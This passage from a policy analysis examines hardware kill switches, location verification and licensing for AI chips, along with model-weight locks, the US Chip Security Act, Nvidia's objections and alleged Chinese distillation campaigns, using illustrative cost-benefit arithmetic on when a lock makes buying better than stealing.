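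Researchers have made some progress on individual parts. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, implements an authenticated kill switch in circuit code for two GPU platforms and verifies that it works as intended. The switch would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. But it acts only when it receives a signal, so it would not stop a disconnected chip, and the thesis does not test a manufactured chip against physical attack.

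No company has announced the firmware version either, although the year Petrie estimated it would take ended in 2025. That estimate assumed a chipmaker would cooperate, and Nvidia says its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches". The Chip Security Act, a US bill on verifying chips' locations, would not require kill switches, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

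Intel On Demand was the main commercial precedent. Intel sold server processors with some features locked until the customer paid for a license, and O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel has since dropped the program, and it archived the code in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have On Demand and suggests that its unpopularity may be the reason.

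The failure of Intel On Demand is a worrying sign that customers might react badly to a processor that needs permission to work. It is weak evidence about security, because Intel was selling optional extras, not trying to keep states from using its chips.

Chips already in use will never have the embedded version. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years until enough chips have the mechanism. The maximum total of eight years is close to Petrie and Aarne's upper estimate for built-in FlexHEG hardware.

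Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch from a certain day, chips without one would provide half of the total after ten months and about 6% after 40 months, but they could still do as much work as before. Their computing power would also keep growing until that day. At the same rate, and ignoring chips that wear out, it would reach about 3.5 times today's level if developing the off-switch took 18 months, and 28 times if it took four years.

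## Location checks, remote shutdown and buyers' objections

An off-switch stops any chip whose owner can't get a new license, whether the chip is in a smuggler's warehouse or in a legitimate data center that has lost its connection. Location verification is more selective because it uses technical or physical checks to establish where a chip is. Whoever controls something the chip needs can then withhold it only from chips in the wrong place. Some of these checks work on chips already on sale, and in the United States location checks have come much closer to becoming law than off-switches have.

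### After a check fails

Finding a smuggled chip doesn't disable it, but the authorizer or manufacturer can then withhold what the chip or its owner still needs. If the chip has an off-switch that shuts it down without a new license, the authorizer can refuse to issue one. The manufacturer can withhold firmware updates, which leaves the chip working but exposed to known flaws, or refuse repairs and technical support. It can also stop selling to the reseller.

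Remote shutdown would be faster, but a disconnected chip never receives the command. Geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, needs no command, but the chip must have a trustworthy way to determine its location.

Only a refused license, a shutdown or a working geofence makes the chip worthless, and Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches, so for now location checks deter mainly by punishment. Suppose a reseller can earn an extra $5 million by diverting 1,000 chips. If a check has a 20% chance of exposing the diversion, and exposure would cost the reseller $30 million in fines and lost business, the expected punishment is $6 million and the diversion no longer pays. But US courts can't easily reach the final buyer in China, who keeps 1,000 working chips even if the reseller goes to prison.

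### Timing a signal

The most discussed technical check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = delay in milliseconds × 300 km ÷ 2

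Suppose a chip's owner has registered it in Singapore. If the chip answers a landmark there in 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometers of that landmark. A reply from Guangzhou, in southern China, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A reply after 20 milliseconds would reveal much less, because the chip might be in Guangzhou or in Singapore on a busy network. Extra delays only make a chip look farther away, so a slow reply is just a reason to investigate, though a fast one can clear an honest owner.

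GPS would be more precise than timing, but its signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, judges timing precise enough for export controls and much harder to fake. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the method has also worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100s.

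The most thorough public assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. CSET puts the accuracy of timing checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another news site. Light travels 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a slight delay in the network or the chip makes the result less accurate. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in.

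Timing also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, the GPU will pass every location check. A well-resourced adversary may also be able to make a diverted chip appear to be in a permitted place. The check relies on the chip's identity key staying inside the chip, so any weakness in the hardware that protects the key also weakens the check.

A different technique checks whether chips are still together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a system in which machines regularly contact their neighbors, and a missing machine stops answering. The system doesn't need to reveal the group's location to outsiders, which may appeal to customers who worry about surveillance. But it wouldn't detect a smuggler who moved the whole group at once.

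### What the checks would cost

The published cost estimates are low. IAPS thinks a timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, doubts that the firmware change would take Nvidia much work, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The same article cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

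These figures probably leave out much of the work. Over its whole life, a $1 million system with 500 landmarks would have $2,000 for each landmark and nothing for investigators. If 1% of a million chips failed to answer for innocent reasons, such as a repair or a spell in storage, investigators would have 10,000 false leads. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which seems more realistic for a system whose alarms have to be followed up.

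### Audits and company declarations

Instead of timing a signal, an inspector can visit a data center and compare the chips' serial numbers with a list. If 5% of the listed chips were missing, an inspector who looked for 60 of them, chosen at random, would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. Visits also work for air-gapped data centers, which have no outside connection, and they don't depend on the chip's software.

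CSET compared methods on accuracy, security, repeatability and whether their results can be verified. It found signal timing and physical inspections the most feasible. Timing is cheaper and scales better to large numbers of chips, while inspectors can find the cause of a suspicious result, so CSET recommends using them together. It rates timing as more robust than inventory software, video inspections, and inspections in which the owner mails in a chip.

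A company attestation, meaning here a company's own declaration that its chips are where they should be and not a report signed by a chip, is weaker. A smuggler can lie in a declaration, although the lie may later help a prosecutor. Declarations also go out of date when chips change hands, so the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed that owners notify the US government whenever they transfer controlled chips.

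CSET would go further and make one organization responsible for keeping a record of where each chip should be, even as chips change owners. That organization might be the chip designer, a trusted third party, or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether a chip that responds from Malaysia is in the right place, or notice that another has stopped responding. CSET also wants a certified third party to run the landmarks, because a chipmaker that ran them would be checking on its own customers.

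Even with all this, CSET expects location verification mainly to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. It warns that the approach has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

### How many chips go missing

Nobody now disputes that smugglers are getting chips into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The scale is much less certain, and CSET treats the exact volume as unknown.

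The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants mandatory location checks, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips were diverted to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. The research group Epoch AI estimates smuggling by running many simulations based on indictments and investigative reporting. Its evidence includes a *Financial Times* report of more than $1 billion in AI chips smuggled between April and July 2025. In a larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China via a pass-through company.

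Epoch also cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia. Timing checks from a landmark in Malaysia could show fairly quickly how many of the chips responded from nearby.

All these figures are based on known smuggling, so any total has to include a guess about the rest. CNAS gave this as a reason to adopt location checks, which it said would show how much smuggling there is and which exporters had handled the missing chips.

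### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require certain advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

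Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the two versions. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the March text at length. That text requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and the definition explicitly includes periodic on-site audits or inventories. The Commerce Department decides what to accept, and if it accepts audits, a company could comply without any technical check on the chip.

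Supporters say this flexibility protects air-gapped data centers, and CSET also recommends letting companies try different methods before regulators settle on one. Rehman objects that operators may know when "periodic" audits are coming, which would give them time to hide evidence.

The committee also allowed more time than the original bill:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
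|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Companies report failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

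If the March version became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030, if at all. Commerce may act sooner. The bill also allows but doesn't require Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. CSET's plan could hardly work without such a record.

The bill doesn't require anyone to disable a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill may be construed as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause prevents regulators from reading such a requirement into the law, but the quoted words wouldn't stop a chipmaker from adding an off-switch voluntarily or Congress from requiring one later. The fund therefore overstates the clause's effect when it describes it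 as an explicit ban on kill switches.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, plans to propose something similar in a 2027 bill. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the license would have to be verified before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

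In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures into the annual defense bill for 2027. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last holdout. He agreed on December 3, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law. But as of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and its deadlines and accepted mechanisms may differ from those in the committee's version.

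### Is it feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, Newsroom America reports.

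Foster wants the bill to pass, so this account deserves some caution. But according to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had already acknowledged that it could build a system to send limited information about a chip's location, and the company now cites such a system as assurance that its customers comply. The trade group may have had a harder problem in mind. Getting a chip to respond to a landmark server is fairly easy, but no one has yet shown that every exported chip can be made to give answers a determined smuggler can't fake, even after several changes of owner.

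Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as free software that helps customers locate their GPUs, monitor their condition and cryptographically verify their integrity (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It combines data from the servers with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. These companies will be able to use it to prove their chips' identity and location in BIS audits, and Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

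Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The announcement came one day before Huang was due to face Congress. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the rule would start, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer who refuses. The software relies on attestation that Nvidia supports only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it would do little about older chips that smugglers have already moved.

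Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 alone. Until now, the GPUs it covers have presumably belonged mostly to customers with nothing to hide. The new rule should reach some customers who have more reason to avoid Fleet Intelligence, but a smuggler who buys through a company that isn't a neocloud may never have to install it.

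Honest customers will bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server maker International Computer Concepts, told Martin that vetted customers in Malaysia already face new compliance requirements. In November 2026, the US government began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Rudometkin's company would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval.

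### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia accepts location checks that customers run themselves, but it rejects any control that lets someone else turn a chip off. It argued for this position in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

The main technical objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Anyone who learned how to trigger it could disable many machines at once, and Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centers. The company argues that good security uses several layers so that no single flaw can bring down a system, and that a built-in switch would be a flaw users couldn't remove.

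Nvidia points to the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but trusted parties held copies of the keys in escrow, and the government could obtain them. Researchers found serious flaws, and the government's ability to get the keys undermined users' confidence. Nvidia fears the same loss of trust in American technology. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

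Proponents of openly documented controls can answer part of this objection. Nvidia objects most strongly to secret backdoors and controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, but an off-switch doesn't have to be secret. Customers could read the design, agree to the terms before buying, and have independent experts examine the chips. The Clipper chip is an imperfect precedent because the government kept its encryption algorithm classified. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading government access. This flaw is better evidence that such controls fail than that hackers will exploit them.

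The objection about a single point of failure is weaker against Petrie's embedded off-switch, which has no shutdown command for an attacker to forge. But anyone who blocked the supply of licenses could still shut down a data center within days, and a design flaw shared by millions of chips would be as dangerous as Nvidia fears. Openness helps experts find such flaws, though they may not find them before the chips go on sale.

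The argument about trust is the hardest to answer. Documentation can convince a Chinese customer that a chip contains nothing except the published off-switch, but not that an American regulator will keep issuing licenses. For that customer, a well-documented, reliable off-switch may be worse than a badly made one. Dividing the keys among several countries would help only if the customer trusted enough of them.

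Fleet Intelligence raises some of the same worry. In 2025, Nvidia distinguished kill switches from optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds, although it can still only report on a chip, not turn it off.

### The H20 and Chinese buyers

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could legally sell in China. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts' statements that the technology to track and remotely disable Nvidia's chips was mature. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had either feature, and Nvidia denied that the chip did.

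In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia then asked some of its suppliers to pause production. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China.

Fear of a shutdown is a plausible motive for some of this. A government that expects a conflict with the United States has good reason not to run its ministries and power grid on chips that Washington might disable. The timing fits too, since the summons came less than three months after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Chinese officials could cite the bill even though it doesn't require a kill switch.

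Chinese officials also had reasons other than fear of backdoors to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips. The *Financial Times* reported that some were offended when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that America was not selling China its best chips and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Beijing also wanted companies to buy from China's own chipmakers, and the order against the RTX Pro 6000D reportedly followed a judgment that domestic chips had become comparable to the ones Nvidia could sell in China. The security complaint may also have been useful in trade negotiations.

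Chinese companies' behavior suggests that they worry less about a shutdown than their regulators do. Some rent advanced chips in foreign data centers, where the owner can cut them off at any moment without special hardware. Others apparently still buy smuggled Nvidia chips, without a warranty or a reliable source of updates. Both groups seem willing to risk losing access in return for better chips. This is only indirect evidence, because a company that can switch to another cloud provider loses less than one whose whole data center stops working.

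Nvidia's later sales don't show how much buyers would mind an off-switch either. By December 2026, the company had stopped selling licensed H200s, a more powerful chip than the H20, and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. American export limits, Chinese pressure to buy domestic chips and fear of a shutdown all reduce sales, so their effects can't be separated in these figures, and no chip with a publicly acknowledged off-switch has been on sale for comparison.

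## When a lock makes buying better than stealing

Some Chinese companies get computing power by renting chips abroad and others by buying smuggled ones, depending on which looks better to them. A lock can change that choice by reducing what a thief expects to gain. The thief may then become a customer if the law allows them to buy or rent and the offer is good enough.

### Comparing theft with purchase

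The earlier formula described a thief who might fail to get the asset. For this comparison, assume that the thief gets it but may fail to unlock it, and that nobody punishes the theft:

gain from theft = u × V − B − C

As before, V is the asset's value in working order, B is the break cost and C is the cost of the theft. The chance that the thief unlocks the asset is u. A buyer's surplus, S, is the asset's value to the buyer minus the price and the burden of any conditions.

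Suppose V is 100, C is 10 and S is 30. Without a lock, theft yields 90 and buying yields 30, so anyone willing to steal has no reason to buy. If a lock costs 30 to attack and attacks succeed half the time, theft yields 50 − 30 − 10 = 10 on average, which is less than the 30 from buying.

| Situation | Gain from theft | Gain from buying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock, sale allowed | 90 | 30 | Steal |
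| Lock with a break cost of 30, sale allowed | 10 | 30 | Buy |
| Lock with a break cost of 30, sale forbidden | 10 | 0 | Steal |
| Lock with a break cost of 60, sale forbidden | −20 | 0 | Neither |

A government that forbids the sale needs a stronger lock. With these numbers, a break cost above 10 makes buying better than stealing if the sale is legal, but the break cost must exceed 40 to prevent theft if the sale is forbidden. Each extra point of surplus for the buyer lowers the necessary break cost by one point.

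Sellers could raise the surplus by cutting prices, but honest customers would get the discount too. If a price cut of 10 won over one would-be thief among a hundred customers, the seller would lose 990 on the other 99. The surplus can also shrink for reasons outside the seller's control. If fear of a shutdown made a locked chip worth 25 less to a foreign buyer, S would fall to 5 and stealing would again be the better choice.

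The formula somewhat overstates the strength of locks because it assumes that the thief pays the whole break cost before finding out whether the attack works. A thief who could cheaply test the lock first would pay the 30 only if the attack would work. The expected gain would then be half of 70, minus 10 for the theft, or 25, which is still slightly less than the gain from buying.

Adversaries can also both buy and steal. A state might lawfully buy a few hundred chips for its hospitals and smuggle ten thousand for its army. The lawful purchase would also give its engineers locked chips to study. Buying replaces theft only if the buyer can get as much as it needs for the use it intends.

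### One break for a model, many for chips

A thief pays the break cost for a model only once, because the readable copy runs on any suitable machine. If ten allied agencies split a break cost of 30, each pays 3. If one of them publishes the readable copy, the break cost falls to zero for everybody, and the locks on other copies no longer protect the model.

Repeated attempts also help a thief of weights much more than a thief of chips. Suppose each attempt to break a lock has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others. Ten attempts on a model give a 65% chance of at least one success, which is enough to unlock it. One attempt on each of ten chips produces one working chip on average. So for weights, u is the chance that anybody's attempt ever succeeds, while for chips it is closer to the share of stolen chips that end up working.

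A chip lock with a single point of failure, such as a signing key that could leak, has the same problem as a lock on weights. This is why Petrie's 2024 work on firmware licensing gives priority to stopping attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

Offline licensing also forces smugglers to keep lying, whereas a stolen model needs no renewal once it has been decrypted. Petrie points out that someone with smuggled chips would need to submit false license applications, and that a regulator who found chips missing during a random inspection could stop licensing them. If licenses lasted 36 days, as in the earlier example, a smuggler would need about ten a year. A 5% risk of exposure with each application would add up to a 40% risk over the year.

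A moderately good lock might therefore be enough to make buying chips more attractive than smuggling them, as long as breaking one chip doesn't help with the next. A lock on weights, however, has to hold against every thief for as long as the model is worth stealing. The two kinds of lock can support each other, because a thief whose chips require licenses may have nowhere to run a stolen model. This would not stop a state that has its own chips or a stock of older ones without locks.

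### What the adversary has to know and want

The lock can prevent the theft only if the thief knows about it beforehand. A thief who discovers it after taking the file has already spent 10 on the theft, and can then either try to break the lock for an expected gain of 20 or buy for a gain of 30. The thief may still buy, but only after the owner has suffered a break-in. If the law forbids the sale, the thief will attack the lock.

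To be deterred, the thief also has to believe that the lock works. Suppose the true chance of breaking it is 10%, but an overconfident agency puts it at 90%. The agency expects to gain 50, so it steals the file. It probably gets nothing from the file, but the lock has not deterred the theft. Conversely, a weak lock that thieves believe is strong can keep them away until somebody shows that it is weak. A published attack such as TEE.fail may therefore reduce deterrence even if no criminal or spy ever uses it.

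Finally, a lock deters only an adversary who wants the asset in working order. An army that captures a data center deprives the owner of the machines even if it can't get them to run, which may be its main goal in a war. A saboteur doesn't need a key to delete files or wreck equipment. Engineers can also take a seized chip apart to study its design without switching it on.

Encryption protects a model's design better than that, because a thief can learn little from a file nobody can read. If the thief decrypts it, though, the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build the model, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes.

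Each of these motives adds a gain that doesn't depend on u. If capturing a set of chips is worth 25 to an army simply because the enemy loses them, and the capture costs 10, the army gains 15 even with a perfect lock. An offer to sell chips to the army doesn't change this.

### Distillation as a way around the lock

An adversary who cannot steal or buy the weights may still be able to copy much of what the model does through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This requires neither the weights nor the key.

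In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and believe it greatly shortened their development times and lowered their costs.

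The agencies' lists of the models that were distilled appear to contain errors, though these don't refute the main accusation. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out later. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), though both companies have a commercial interest in the matter.

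The distillers are also customers. NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, or use resellers to get around the American companies' geographic restrictions. They pay for the answers but break the terms of use. This makes it hard to offer buying as an alternative to theft, because anyone who can buy answers can also train on them, however well the weights are locked.

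In the illustrative example, suppose distillation captures 60 of the model's 100 points of value and costs 15, for a gain of 45. Without a lock, the adversary still does better by stealing the weights, for a gain of 90. With the lock, stealing gains 10 and buying for ordinary use gains 30, so the adversary distills. The lock halves the adversary's gain, which may be well worth doing, but it doesn't make the adversary an honest customer.

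The agencies advise AI companies to practice a form of deterrence by denial, subtly altering their responses when they suspect distillation so that the copy turns out worse. If this reduced the value captured from 60 to 40, distillation would yield 25 and buying would become the best choice. However, a company may sometimes suspect an honest buyer, who would then get worse answers for the same money, which would lower S.

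Threats of punishment look less promising here. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, Axios reported. The US government promised to fight back, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that its plan would frighten Chinese labs. The accusations the three agencies published four months later suggest Uren was right, although some of the activity they describe predates the promise.

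There is no good evidence yet that locks push anyone toward distillation. The distillation campaigns began when few if any frontier models had protections that would make stolen weights useless, so the companies must have had other reasons to prefer distillation. It was probably cheaper and safer than breaking into an American company. The campaigns do show that these companies had a workable alternative to stealing weights, and locking the weights doesn't remove it.

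Better defenses against distillation can also make weights a more tempting target, as Anthropic expects. In the example, suppose an adversary can't buy and its gain from distillation has dropped to 25. It would do better to steal the weights if they are unlocked, for a gain of 90, but not if they are locked, for a gain of 10. Companies that make distillation harder therefore need a lock more.

### Stealing know-how instead of weights

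A thief who can't use a stolen model might instead steal the knowledge of how to build one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include more efficient ways to train a model and better ways to select its training data.

Such insights can be worth more than weights. A stolen model works immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

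A thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to benefit from stolen know-how. A criminal group would mostly lack these, though it could sell the know-how to someone who has them. Well-equipped AI companies and states can use it directly, and they are also the adversaries most likely to give up on a locked model and look for something else.

Know-how is harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but the ideas behind them exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are small. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through a conversation at a party. Limiting outgoing bandwidth would slow the theft of a two-terabyte file of weights but would not prevent that kind of leak.

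Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights, compared with the 38 RAND found for weights. The experts they consulted considered human intelligence, such as recruiting or tricking employees, highly feasible for adversaries at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. The evidence comes from a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 specialists, along with a literature search. It is useful as informed opinion about what thieves could do, but it doesn't count actual thefts.

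Better protection soon interferes with research. RAND's two highest levels of security for insights involve strict travel rules and screening of staff as they leave secure areas. The highest level also bans remote work and may include living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. That judgment could become outdated if the company locked its weights so well that thieves lost interest in them.

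Stolen know-how also makes locks on chips less effective. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A rival who stole a year's worth of this progress could do with about 3,300 chips what had previously taken 10,000. If an off-switch then disabled two-thirds of the rival's smuggled chips, the rival could still do about as much as it could before the theft.

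It is unclear how much these shortcuts have contributed so far. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, an order of magnitude less than leading American models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute its success at least partly to algorithmic innovations. The three agencies call the figure misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek itself excluded earlier research and experiments from it, and analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek's own ideas, its distillation and its large stock of chips may all have contributed, and the public figures don't separate their effects.

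### How fast stolen weights lose their lead

A stolen model is worth most while nobody can get an equally good one for free. Companies such as Moonshot and Amazon publish the weights of some of their models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run. A thief's advantage lasts roughly as long as these open-weight models take to match the stolen one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many tests. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, 2026, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

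The lag is longer for hacking skills. Barry compared the leading models for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had run its own tests a few months earlier. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

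| Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Llama 3.1 405B, general ability, at release | 71 days |
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, general ability, at release | 130 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability, at release | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
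| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

These lags make it useful to delay a thief. Suppose a stolen model is worth the same amount to the thief each day until a free equivalent appears, and nothing after that. If the free model arrives after 64 days, a lock that takes 30 days to break removes 47% of the value. In the earlier example, V falls from 100 to 53, and the thief goes from gaining 10 to losing about 13. The lock then deters the thief even if the law forbids the sale.

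The same 30 days matter less to a thief who mainly wants hacking skills. With a lag of six and a half months, the lock removes about 15% of the value, and the theft still yields a gain of about 2. Chips lose value even more slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an old generation takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier, so a month's delay would reduce the value of stolen chips by 3% or less.

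The lags probably understate how long some stolen weights would stay valuable. They start from a model's public release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Someone who stole an unreleased model would gain that extra time. An average score can also hide an unusual ability that no free model has. A stolen model that has fallen behind is still useful to someone who lacks the chips or expertise to do better, though a free one would serve just as well.

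Open-weight models may already be good enough for some thieves. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. A criminal group that can download such a model has less reason to buy or steal a better one.

The lags also depend on distillation. The three agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro. If they are right and American companies get much better at preventing distillation, open-weight models might take longer to catch up. Stolen weights would then keep their value for longer, and a lock that delayed the thief by a month would achieve less.

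### The case that locks would enlarge trade

A lock might also persuade a government to change the law, which the example has so far treated as fixed. Petrie argues that licensing could let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, including customers in China. He sees this as a reason for companies such as Nvidia to build the mechanism voluntarily.

A government might value the export of a batch of chips at 20 and the harm from their misuse at 100, again with invented numbers. If officials put the chance of misuse at 30%, the expected harm is 30, so they forbid the sale. With a lock, they could refuse new licenses as soon as they discovered the misuse, which might limit the harm to 40. The expected harm then falls to 12, and the sale makes sense. The lock thus discourages theft both by making stolen chips harder to use and by giving the buyer a lawful alternative.

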